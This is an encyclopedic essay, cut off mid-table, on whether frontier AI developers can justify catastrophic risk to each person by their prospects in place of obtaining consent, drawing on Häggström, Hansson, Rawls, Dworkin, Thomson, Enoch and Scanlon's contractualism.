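# Justifying AI risk to each person in advance instead of asking for consent

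## Why anyone would justify a risk instead of asking permission

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, expose everyone else to some risk of catastrophe, and hardly any of those people have agreed to it. Someone who wants to justify endangering another person can ask for their permission, or can try to show that the risk is acceptable from that person's own point of view, given what anyone can know before the outcome. Philosophers have worked on the second approach since the social-contract theories of the 1970s. In 2025 and 2026 it was applied to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human beings at nearly every mental task.

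"Catastrophe" here covers harms of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, uses the word for harms on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Most of the philosophical argument is about the worst catastrophes, in which an AI system takes control of the world from people and perhaps kills all of them.

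### A taxi and a model release

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström starts *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passenger whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no.

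Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had not yet released GPT-5 when he was writing. He sees three differences. First, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model causes disaster. Second, the stakes are far larger on both sides, because the model could benefit many millions of customers instead of saving five minutes, and it puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. Third, unlike the driver, Altman has asked permission from "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives are at risk. Häggström thinks these differences oblige Altman to show even more restraint than the driver.

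The point about stakes is weaker than it looks, because the jump is absurd mainly for how little each passenger gets out of it. A passenger with forty years left to live who accepts a 1% chance of death gives up about 146 days of life on average to save five minutes. That is a terrible bargain, and we can see this without a theory of consent. If the driver were rushing the same passenger to hospital with a burst appendix, the same 1% might be well worth it. The taxi case therefore combines two objections, that the risk is a bad deal for the people who bear it and that they have not agreed to it. Both apply to the jump, but they may not both apply to AI.

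OpenAI does consult some people. Before it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it gave early access to outside testers. One of them, the biosecurity group SecureBio, had about three weeks with the model and found a weakness in its safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026), which OpenAI then fixed. Within the company, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions, according to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company can also decide against a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 in September (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026).

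Governments have some say too. OpenAI restricted a release in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). That month's executive order set up voluntary reviews but no compulsory licence (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). By October the administration had still not published the framework it uses, leaving unclear, among other things, which models it covers (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Under California's frontier AI law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). None of these procedures asks the people exposed to the risk for permission. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a similar mismatch, judging AI users and the general public most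 vulnerable to the risks, but developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them.

### The veto problem

Asking everyone for permission is harder when a risk affects many people. Medicine comes close to doing so, but a doctor usually treats one patient at a time. Under the rule of informed consent, a single patient with no expertise can veto some treatments, even against the will of many physicians, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, counts scale among the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

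Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes what would happen if everyone affected by a risk had to agree to it. Anyone could forbid others to drive in their town, because each extra car slightly raises everybody's chance of dying in traffic. A driver could retaliate by forbidding a neighbour to heat a house with coal, because the smoke is bad for the driver's lungs. Hansson calls the result, with everybody blocking everybody else, "a society of stalemates". The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives the example of a factory that a whole society needs but that a few people living nearby could stop.

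If only, say, a majority has to agree, the project can go ahead, but the people who voted against it bear a risk they refused. In a 2006 article that Häggström quotes, Hansson declined to call this informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He also objected to using informed consent outside the clinic because nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, and because people who can only accept or refuse a finished plan have had no part in drawing up the alternatives. With a risk of extinction, the affected group is fairly clear, since it includes everyone alive, but the objection about finished plans applies fully to AI.

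It is less clear how much the stalemate argument proves about AI. Its examples are the small risks that people impose on one another every day with cars and coal stoves, and a rule that forbids those is plainly too strict. But when a project puts every life at risk at once, someone could accept that a single refusal should stop it. Häggström comes close to this view in the 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, but grants that requiring universal consent would amount to a blanket prohibition and asks for a solid majority of the world's population instead. Hansson also points out that sometimes every option carries risk. A woman with an incurable disease might object that a halt to AI research endangers her. It isn't obvious that she has a veto too, since declining to build something differs from putting her in danger, but a rule of unanimous consent doesn't help answer her objection.

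We also can't simply pick a probability below which a risk needs no defence. Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, argues that people who think stealing a penny violates someone's rights recognise no minimum size of harm, so they have no principled way to set a minimum probability of harm either. Engineers and regulators do set such limits, but for frontier AI even the method for setting them is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open problem how to define criteria for acceptable risk that are meaningfully connected to actual harms.

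Hansson's own solution starts with a person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. He then tries out rules for when others may override it, and revises each one as it fails. If it were enough that total benefits exceed total risks, society could endanger one person for the convenience of the rest. Requiring that the endangered person herself benefit more than she risks would stop all traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for her. Hansson therefore lets people trade, so that she and the stranger each put up with the other's driving. The trade can also be indirect, as when she lives beside a factory whose product she never buys, while people elsewhere live beside the factory that makes what she does buy. This would still allow a society in which a protected class gets nearly all the advantages and workers in dangerous jobs do barely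 better than they would outside society, so Hansson adds a demand for fair shares. His provisional final version allows people to expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

A factory owner who wants to expose Ms. Smith (the name is Hansson's) to a risk must justify exposing her in particular, and a large benefit to the country is not enough. This is very close to justifying a risk to each person. It also suggests that frontier AI will be hard to justify. Drivers endanger each other, but the public poses no comparable danger to AI companies, so nearly all of the justification would have to come from what each person stands to gain.

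### The terms of the argument

Actual consent is permission that a person gives voluntarily, while informed and free to refuse. A patient gives it by signing a consent form after the surgeon explains the operation. Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would give under stated conditions, whether or not they actually give it. Paramedics rely on hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious cyclist, who would presumably agree if awake.

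Contractualism is the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is right if it accords with principles no one could reasonably reject. Flatmates can reasonably reject a rule that the newest arrival does all the washing-up, but probably not one requiring quiet after midnight. In this theory, a complaint is one person's objection to a policy, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose compared with the alternative. When a council moves a bus stop, a man who cannot walk the extra distance has a stronger complaint than a commuter who loses two minutes. A contractualist compares the man's complaint with each commuter's individually and does not add the commuters' complaints together.

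Judging a policy ex ante means judging it by the prospects it gives each person before anyone knows the outcome. A raffle in which everyone holds one ticket treats them all alike ex ante. An ex post judgement looks at how people fare in the outcomes the policy may produce. In the raffle, one person ends up with a bicycle and the rest lose the price of a ticket. An ex post judgement can be made before the draw, because everybody already knows that somebody will lose.

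In an example from Hansson, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 0.9 chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimizes expected deaths, at 0.9 compared with 10 for venting. Hansson holds that a rational person might still refuse to send him, out of fairness to him. Ex ante contractualism, which discounts each complaint by the harm's improbability for that person, supports the refusal, since the repairman's complaint is 900 times as strong as any neighbour's. Ex post, however, venting the gas will almost certainly kill somebody (if the risks are independent, the chance that all the neighbours survive is about 1 in 22,000), and whoever dies will lose as much as the repairman would have.

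Under the ex ante Pareto principle, which covers cases with less conflict, one should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than every alternative. Expected well-being is the average of how well a person might fare, weighted by probability. A school that picks the more reliable of two equally priced coach companies improves every pupil's prospects, even if the coach then breaks down. If the choice worsened even one pupil's prospects, the principle would no longer apply and somebody would have to weigh complaints. Häggström's bridge jump fails on either approach, because it worsens the prospects of everyone in the car.

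### Three claims that can come apart

A defender of AI development might say that the risk is worth taking for each person, judged by that person's own prospects. One could use forecasts to dispute this claim about AI and people's lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for something close to it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

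Even if a risk can be justified to each person in this way, it doesn't follow that their actual consent is unnecessary. Surgery shows why it might still be needed. An operation may give a dying patient far better odds than doing nothing, but if the patient is awake and competent, the surgeon still has to ask, and must stop if the answer is no. Someone could therefore accept everything Bostrom says about prospects and still think that AI companies wrong people by going ahead without permission. On the other hand, most people seem content for drivers not to ask each pedestrian for permission, since the arrangement benefits nearly everyone, including pedestrians. Someone could agree that good prospects are enough in this way but deny that AI development offers them.

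Even if good prospects make permission unnecessary, it doesn't follow that a citizens' panel can decide whether the justification succeeds. Such a panel consists of perhaps forty or a hundred ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate. To tell whether the prospects are good, they would need probabilities that, as Häggström points out, nobody can reliably supply. They would also have to judge for people in very different situations, since a man of eighty with heart failure may gain from a gamble that is reckless for a girl of ten. A panel could be sincere and unanimous and still be wrong about either of them. It might also judge well and find that the justification fails.

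Members of such a panel could either give permission on everyone's behalf or only judge whether the reasons offered to each person are good ones. If they give permission, the people who would have refused still bear a risk they never accepted, which is also the problem with majority consent. If they only judge the reasons, they don't have to claim to consent for anyone, but the value of their verdict depends on how reliably they judge correctly.

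## Whether an imagined agreement can replace a real one: the argument since the 1970s

Philosophers used imagined agreements to justify real rules long before anyone applied the method to AI. Most later attempts to justify a risk by what each person would accept in advance derive from two of these agreements, one proposed by the economist John Harsanyi and the other by the philosopher John Rawls.

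### What the parties know

Harsanyi, from the 1950s on, and Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), both imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing which place in it they would occupy. Rawls called this lack of knowledge a veil of ignorance and the situation the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a hypothetical agreement by free and equal persons on the basic terms of their cooperation. Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls thought such a meeting had ever happened. The ignorance makes the choice impartial, because a woman who doesn't know whether she is a surgeon or a cleaner can't favour her own job.

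Harsanyi's parties know that they have an equal chance of being anyone, while Rawls's have no basis for estimating probabilities. Suppose they must choose between two societies of three people. In the first, the three lives reach levels of 90, 60 and 15 on some scale of well-being, and in the second 50, 45 and 40. One of Harsanyi's parties expects (90 + 60 + 15)/3 = 55 in the first society and 45 in the second, so she picks the first. She will always pick the society with the highest average, which makes her a utilitarian. One of Rawls's parties can't calculate an expected level without probabilities. Rawls argued that she should follow a rule called maximin, which compares the worst places, 15 and 40, and pick the second society. He thought such people would agree on the largest political liberty for each that is compatible with the same liberty for all, and would allow inequalities only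 where these benefit the worst-off.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by maximin. In his example, a New Yorker with a dull job offer at home and an excellent one in Chicago would have to stay in New York under this rule, because the plane might crash. Rawls meant the rule only for the basic institutions of a society, but the example shows how much a choice can depend on probabilities when the worst outcome is death. Harsanyi's parties will accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough gain, while people who follow maximin will refuse unless every alternative includes an outcome just as bad.

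The ex ante Pareto principle differs from both contracts because it uses people's actual prospects. An eighty-year-old man with heart failure and a ten-year-old girl have very different prospects, but behind the veil they would both reason as someone who might turn out to be either. Harsanyi's parties could therefore accept a gamble that is bad for the girl if it is good enough for enough other people.

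### Dworkin's objection

In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1973) granted that Rawls's parties would choose Rawls's principles but questioned why their choice should matter to anyone else. Signing a contract gives others a reason to hold the signers to it, even if one of them misjudged his own interests. A hypothetical contract gives no such reason, since it is "no contract at all".

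Suppose a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would have sold it for $100 if someone had offered. On Tuesday he learns its value. Dworkin points out that no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

Imaginary agreements can still be useful in an argument. In Dworkin's example, two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first player may say "you would have agreed to this if we'd discussed it beforehand", but in Dworkin's view this is only a vivid way of saying that throwing the hand in is fair. If the second player can show that it isn't fair, the imagined agreement gives him no further reason to throw it in.

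Rawls had already said something similar in a passage Dworkin quotes, where he explains that we should care about the original position because we do in fact accept its conditions, or could come to accept them on reflection. The usual reply to Dworkin is now that the contract shows us reasons and doesn't create an obligation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, contract theories are distinctive because their justification comes from rational agreement and not from some outside reason. If the agreement only shows us reasons, we could state those reasons and leave the agreement out. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) drew this conclusion in *The Realm of Rights*. She called hypothetical consent an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of the facts that really make an act permissible, and suspected that the same was true throughout political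 theory, including Scanlon's contractualism.

Dworkin also distinguished a person's antecedent interest from their actual interest, which is the distinction between ex ante and ex post. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in someone's antecedent interest even if the horse loses. Dworkin saw a danger in relying on antecedent interest. Someone might sensibly sell a ticket on a long shot for twice its price before the race, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take the ticket for that sum when the horse is about to win.

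A justification based on people's real prospects is stronger here than Rawls's contract because it doesn't rely on what people would choose if they knew less than they do. Dworkin accepted that showing a principle to be in everyone's interest would be a sound argument for its fairness. The ticket example still gives reason for caution, however. If an AI developer can justify a risk to each person in January but tests go badly in June, the January justification doesn't cover continuing.

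### Whether a risk infringes a right

Someone who starts from rights will consider what a person may forbid before considering what would be good for her. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) held that individuals have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even for good ends. Risk is a problem for this view because almost everything people do carries some. Nozick thought that prohibiting every risky act would restrict people's lives too much. He considered allowing risky acts as long as those who carry them out compensate their victims, but he thought people would fear some harms, such as assault, even if they were sure of being compensated.

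His solution lets people prohibit some risky acts if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. He needed this to defend the state. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he let a dominant protective agency stop outsiders from enforcing their rights privately, because private enforcement endangers everyone nearby, but held that the agency owes them compensation. If Nozick's approach is applied to AI, developers can't promise to compensate people for a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive, which counts in favour of a ban, but those who impose one might owe something to the people it disadvantages. Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, complained that Nozick supplies no theory of rights, so it is also unclear how far those rights reach.

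In Thomson's own example, a landowner throws a log into the highway, and a man who walks there every morning sees it in time and doesn't trip. Thomson points out that if the landowner infringed the man's rights by putting him at risk, he may also have infringed the rights of everyone who could have got there and tripped, including a man who was in Hong Kong that day but might have flown in. She tries limiting the right to high risks, but can't say how high the risk must be, or even which harm it must be a risk of, since a fall might cause a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. She concludes that playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong because it puts him at high risk without good reason, and that we can explain this without saying he has a right against risk.

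In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024), Martin Smith describes two cases that challenge the view that people have a right only against high risks. In the first, someone picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping man. With six chambers, the chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000, yet nobody may do this for fun, and a bystander may use force to stop it. In the second, a man can dump poison in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people. If only the neighbour's risk counts as high, the view implies that he should choose the river, even though he will probably harm somebody there.

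The philosopher David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, therefore holds that every imposed risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason makes the infringement permissible. On this view, a woman making toast infringes her neighbours' rights because she might start a fire. Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for so little.

Thomson describes consent as giving up a claim, which is a right against a particular person that they do something or refrain from it. If Ann tells Ben he may pinch her nose, she gives up her claim that he not do so, and he becomes free to do it. If he gets her consent by threats or lies, she keeps her claim. A benefit to Ann isn't enough to waive her claim either, because she has to waive it herself. A man who repaints his neighbour's fence without asking doesn't have her permission, even if he improves the fence.

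A benefit can also be a strong enough reason to override a claim without cancelling it. Someone who takes a stranger's medicine in an emergency may act permissibly, but a rights theorist can say that this person still owes the stranger compensation. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines this position as one way of reconciling rights against risk with ordinary life.

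Thomson also argues that people's prospects can justify killing someone who objects. A runaway trolley is heading for five track workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The six workers drew lots for their positions that morning. Before the draw, each had a five-in-six chance of surviving such an accident if the bystander would turn the trolley, and a one-in-six chance if he wouldn't. Thomson concludes that because turning it was to everyone's advantage before the draw, the bystander may turn it now, even though the man on the side track objects.

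Dworkin's painting seems to show the opposite, but the cases differ. Until the draw each worker really had better odds, and only because the bystander would act whoever turned out to be the loser. The owner of the painting gained nothing from an offer that nobody made. The argument also has narrow limits. Thomson denies that a surgeon may kill a healthy person to save five with his organs, because healthy people know who they are and their chances would get worse. (In 2008 she changed her mind and argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley.)

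### Three patients

In an example of Thomson's, a falling tree has crushed David's leg. He is unconscious and will die unless a doctor amputates at once. Nearly everyone thinks the doctor may proceed. On Thomson's account, the doctor may do so because it is good for David, as long as nothing about him, such as a deep commitment to Christian Science, outweighs that good. Dworkin, in a similar case, gives some weight to the fact that the man would have agreed, and says he has lost nothing by not being consulted. Justification is enough without consent here because nobody can ask David, and nothing the doctor knows about him suggests he would object.

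Now suppose David is awake and thinking clearly, and would agree to the amputation if asked. The doctor, certain of this, puts him to sleep and amputates without telling him. The operation is as good for David as it was when he was unconscious, and he would have agreed to it as readily. But he has lost the chance to decide. The benefit to him was enough to justify the operation when he was unconscious, but it is not enough when he can answer.

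In the third case David is awake and refuses the operation, although it is in his interest. In a footnote Thomson credits the philosopher Mark Johnston with an observation about a patient who is only flirting with Christian Science. The doctor may operate if the patient is unconscious, but not if he is conscious and refuses because of that flirtation. "I have no explanation for this difference," Thomson writes. This is a serious gap in her account, which rests on what is good for the patient. That is the same whether he is awake or not, so his refusal evidently matters in its own right.

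Some people exposed to AI risk, such as babies, can't give or refuse consent, like the unconscious David. Most people can, and some would refuse. David's doctor can't ask him because of his injury, whereas a developer who can't ask the public in time may have chosen the timetable. This difference counts against the argument, which a developer might make, that everyone is in effect unconscious because nobody can obtain eight billion signatures.

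### What an imagined yes can protect

David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) offers an explanation of the difference that puzzled Thomson. Enoch starts with the example that hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person. Whether a hypothetical substitute will do depends on why we wanted the real thing, so Enoch asks why we want actual consent and identifies two concerns.

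He calls the first nonalienation, or living by one's own deep commitments. A Christian Scientist who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds identifies with her refusal. A patient who refuses because he is afraid of needles may wish he didn't have that fear. If both are unconscious, Enoch thinks a doctor may give the second patient the transfusion, but that giving it to the first is an assault on who she is, which is at least a moral problem. Neither would have agreed if awake, so the difference depends on what each would accept if we set aside attitudes that they themselves don't endorse. Here an imagined agreement can partly replace a real one. The agreement is also more than a by-product of the patient's particular reasons, because the doctor needn't know whether an ordinary patient would accept the transfusion from love of life, fear of death or a wish to finish a philosophy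 paper, as long as she would accept it.

Enoch's other concern is sovereignty, or having the last word on certain matters. His daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but if he insists on having the salt, he thinks the decision is his, even if he would decide differently under better conditions. Sovereignty is at stake when a conscious patient refuses, but mostly not when she is unconscious, which fits Thomson's pair of cases. Enoch is less strict than most doctors would be, because he isn't sure that it would always be wrong to override the conscious patient who fears needles.

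Enoch holds that sovereignty matters so much in politics that no theory can base a government's authority on hypothetical consent. A dictatorship that follows all its subjects' deepest commitments is still a dictatorship if they have no say. He mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it, but it is hard to deny. If he is right, a developer who shows that a risk serves everyone's deepest aims has addressed only one of the two concerns, and sovereignty remains.

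However, Enoch's example concerns salt on his own plate, whereas one person's actions can put others at risk. Giving people a veto over their neighbours' coal stoves would create the stalemates that Hansson described. The subjects of the dictatorship lack a share in decisions, and they could have one without each holding a veto.

### Having a say as a reason

A contractualist might claim that Scanlon's test already respects people in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractualism argues that when we follow principles another person couldn't reasonably reject, we follow principles that person has authorised. Enoch could reply that the other person has authorised nothing. Contractualists have a better answer in Scanlon's account of the value of choice, which he developed in the 1980s and in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

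Scanlon observes that people have reasons to want outcomes to depend on their choices. Choosing may be the best way to get what they like, as when ordering from a menu. It can also give the result a meaning it would otherwise lack, which is why someone may want to choose his wife's present himself even if a friend has better taste. And where adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them marks her as incompetent or inferior. A person can raise any of these reasons against a principle, so under the contractualist test she can object to having no say even when the outcome is good for her.

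In one of Scanlon's examples, a city has to dig up hazardous waste and move it. Officials put up fences and warn the residents, but one man ignores the warnings out of curiosity and breathes in the dust. His complaint is weaker than it would have been without a warning, because the officials gave him a good opportunity to avoid the harm. But he never agreed to be exposed, and his foolishness doesn't make his illness any less bad. People who live with a risk of AI takeover have no similar opportunity to avoid it, so their complaint isn't weakened in this way.

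A vote would give each person little control, since one vote among eight billion would hardly ever change the result. But exclusion is still insulting, as people who have lived without the vote can testify, and the insult seems worse when a few executives decide for everyone else. On Scanlon's account, a contractualist weighs the complaint about having no say against others, such as that of a patient who will die if development stops, and a strong enough reason could outweigh it. If Enoch is right about sovereignty, weighing the complaint is not enough, because a person whose wish for a say is outweighed still has no say.

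### Cars, planes and vaccines

Those who think justification is enough can point to ordinary life. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission to put them at risk, and airlines don't ask the people who live under flight paths. Health workers normally ask people before vaccinating them, but the oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread to people who never took it and, on rare occasions, paralyse them. Few people think these practices are wrong, so individual consent can't be a general requirement.

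Pedestrians accept these risks, if they do, because they get a great deal in return: ambulances, deliveries, a wide choice of jobs, and the freedom to drive themselves. The risk from any one driver is tiny, but pedestrians bear the total from all drivers, which is not small. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly one resident in 8,500. Over a lifetime that adds up to nearly 1%, about the same as the risk in Häggström's bridge jump.

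A risk isn't justified just by being customary, either. Smith reports Nozick's suggestion that mining, trains and cars differ from Russian roulette with very long odds because they have value for society and are a normal part of people's lives. Smith objects that using a toaster would be no worse if hardly anyone owned one, and that roulette would be no better if it were a tradition. He also argues that intentions don't make the difference. In his example, a man's toaster breaks and someone offers him toast for playing long-odds roulette on a sleeper. The man wants only the toast, but what he does is hardly better than playing for its own sake. Developers who say they don't want a catastrophe are surely sincere, but on this argument their sincerity isn't much of a defence. Reciprocity, the feature Hansson relied on, better explains the difference between toast and roulette. A woman who makes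 toast puts her neighbour at risk, but the neighbour is free to make toast too, while the sleeper gets nothing out of the roulette.

Thomson also says that if a town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, it would not be wrong to throw a log there, even if someone chose to walk along it every day. In her view, a legitimate legislature can remove some of people's rights by passing a law, even if a better law was available. It has this power only if the people it governs have a voice in the process, and she finds it natural to treat that voice as their consent. If so, traffic and aviation are not examples of justification replacing consent. A pedestrian who dislikes the speed limit cannot veto it, but she can vote for a council that will lower it. These examples show that a public decision can take the place of asking each person, so they give little support to a company that has neither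 asked each person nor obtained a public decision.

A risk of catastrophe from AI may lack most of what makes the risk from traffic acceptable. The benefits could be widely shared, as Bostrom assumes in his comparison with surgery. But a single developer's contribution to the danger may be large, and the public doesn't endanger the developer in return. American reviews of new models are voluntary, and people in Kenya or Brazil have no vote on American law. After a crash, engineers can redesign the junction and courts can award damages. Governments could supply some of what is missing by licensing releases or by taxing the gains and sharing them out, and a treaty could give other countries a voice. But after a catastrophe with no survivors, nobody could be compensated and the policy couldn't be corrected, even with these measures in place.

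## How contractualists came to judge risks by each person's prospects, 1998 to 2015

Unlike Harsanyi and Rawls, Scanlon does not put people behind a veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people in his theory know their own circumstances, and that they take account of everyone else because they want to be able to justify themselves to others. The theory therefore looks well suited to justifying a risk to each actual person. But contractualists disagreed for years about whether someone at risk may object to the harm itself or only to her chance of suffering it.

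### The test of 1998

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist first compares principles that everyone might follow in these cases, such as one requiring them to save the life and one requiring them to prevent the headaches. Each principle would put people in certain positions, which Scanlon calls standpoints. Some people would have headaches under the first principle, while someone in Ann's position would die under the second.

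The contractualist then compares the objections that people in these positions could raise. Under Scanlon's rule, as Suikkanen (2019) sets it out in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. A person with a headache therefore can't reasonably reject the principle that saves Ann, but Ann can reasonably reject the principle that lets her die. An act is wrong if it breaks the principles that no one can reasonably reject, so it would be wrong to let Ann die, however many headaches that would prevent.

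The number of headaches makes no difference because Scanlon allows only personal reasons. People may object to what a principle does to them, but not on behalf of a group or because it makes the world worse overall. Rüger explains the thought behind this restriction by quoting C. S. Lewis, who points out that when two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, nobody is suffering twice as much, even if the room can be said to contain twice as much pain.

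Personal reasons can concern more than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive if nine people in ten keep off it. A rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk there is disrespectful to everyone else, and they can object to it even if they would prefer a rule that keeps everybody off. Wanting to have a say, which Scanlon discusses under the value of choice, can also be a personal reason.

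Scanlon also requires these reasons to be generic, meaning that anyone in a given position would have them. Aaron James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, recalls Scanlon's example of the Joneses, who are so fortunate that they will probably never need anyone's help. When Scanlon judges a principle of mutual aid, he ignores their good luck. He considers how important it is to get help if one needs it, and how inconvenient it is to give it.

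Scanlon leaves out the Joneses' low chance of needing help, even though it is a fact about their prospects, and this complicates the idea of judging a risk by each person's own prospects. A contractualist could perhaps treat being old and seriously ill as one standpoint and being young and healthy as another, so that age and health would count in judging the risks of AI. But a woman who would stake her life on superintelligence because she loves gambling wouldn't get a standpoint of her own.

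### Objecting to the harm itself

In 1998 Scanlon held that people may object to the full harm, without discounting it for being unlikely. Suikkanen explains that Scanlon was worried about rules like a lottery for medical experiments, which would let doctors pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. The lottery could improve everyone's prospects, since each person would probably benefit from the research and escape selection. If people could object only to their small chance of selection, nobody would have a good objection. Scanlon thought it plainly wrong to force such experiments on an unwilling few.

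The same refusal to discount would condemn driving. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob lives in a large city and benefits from cars every day. A driver who has done nothing wrong hits and kills him while he is walking his dog. Bob would have been better off if the city had banned driving, and his death is a heavier burden than the inconvenience a ban would cause anyone else. Millions of people drive every day, so someone is almost certain to end up in Bob's position, and that person's objection is enough to defeat any principle that permits driving, even if nobody knows beforehand who it will be.

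The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford pressed this difficulty in *The Demandingness of Scanlon's Contractualism* (2003), using activities such as air travel that endanger some people who gain nothing from them. She concluded, in a passage Morgan-Knapp quotes in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (2015), that the theory would justify making millions of people much poorer to remove an extremely remote risk of death to a few, as long as the lives of those millions would still be well worth living. Scanlon had suggested that taking reasonable precautions is enough. But as James points out, if the victim may object to the death itself, the burden of further precautions has to be weighed against a premature death and will rarely outweigh it.

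In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2012), Barbara Fried argued more generally that many of the principles contractualists had proposed amount to aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Morgan-Knapp gives an extreme example, in which someone who goes to sleep might miss a telemarketer's call, and the telemarketer might then go home early and die in a lightning strike.

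That example exaggerates the problem a little. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that a sensible ex post contractualist would worry only about harms that are foreseeable because so many people are exposed that somebody will probably suffer. This excludes one person's nap but still includes aviation and nearly everything else that a large population does every day.

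### James's case for judging in advance

James saw a dilemma for contractualists. If people can object to actual outcomes, the risks that most public policy creates become hard to justify. If they can object only to expected outcomes, contractualism may amount to the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to replace. James thought contractualists should judge by expected outcomes and then show that this differs from adding up costs and benefits.

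Part of the case for judging risks in advance concerns what people can know. An ex post contractualist can let an official rely on the available evidence, but whether she did the right thing still depends on facts she couldn't have known. An ex ante contractualist must deny that luck can make an act right or wrong in this way. Judging in advance also gives the burdens of caution their proper weight. Giving up air travel is a small burden compared with dying, but a large one compared with a very small chance of dying.

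What someone ought to take into account can also depend on their position. The chance of killing somebody on one careful drive to the store may be too small for a shopper to think about. But a traffic authority that can see the pattern over thousands of trips should consider that chance when setting the rules. A company whose AI system reaches hundreds of millions of people is in a position more like the authority's. According to James, a victim can still have a complaint on this view if the person who hurt her could have known that someone in her situation would probably get hurt.

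To keep his view distinct from cost-benefit analysis, James adds a condition. An official may follow a rule that adds up costs and benefits only if the rule improves people's prospects in general and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks she bears. The condition also gives him an answer to the lottery for medical experiments. In his view, the issue is how much weight to give a person's interest in deciding what happens to her own body, not her probability of selection, and that interest might rule out considering the benefits to others at all. He admits that a harder case remains, in which only a forced lottery would produce advances that save millions of people.

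James's answer works only because it appeals to a reason other than people's prospects. The wish to have a say might similarly count against a favourable gamble on AI, although control over one's body may be a special case.

### One million children

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) developed the ex ante view in the most detail. In his example Mass Vaccination, a virus will kill one million children if nobody acts, and only one of three vaccines can be produced. Vaccine 1 (the partial vaccine) saves every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 (the risky vaccine) gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, and each child's outcome is independent of the others'. Vaccine 3 (the selective vaccine) leaves 999,000 children unharmed, but the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their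 genes, are certain to die.

Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death. The expected value is 8 for a child who receives the partial vaccine and 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99 for a child who receives the risky one.

| Vaccine | Each child's prospects beforehand | Worst result for any child |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | 8 for everyone | 8 |
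| Risky | 9.99 for everyone | 0, for about 1,000 children |
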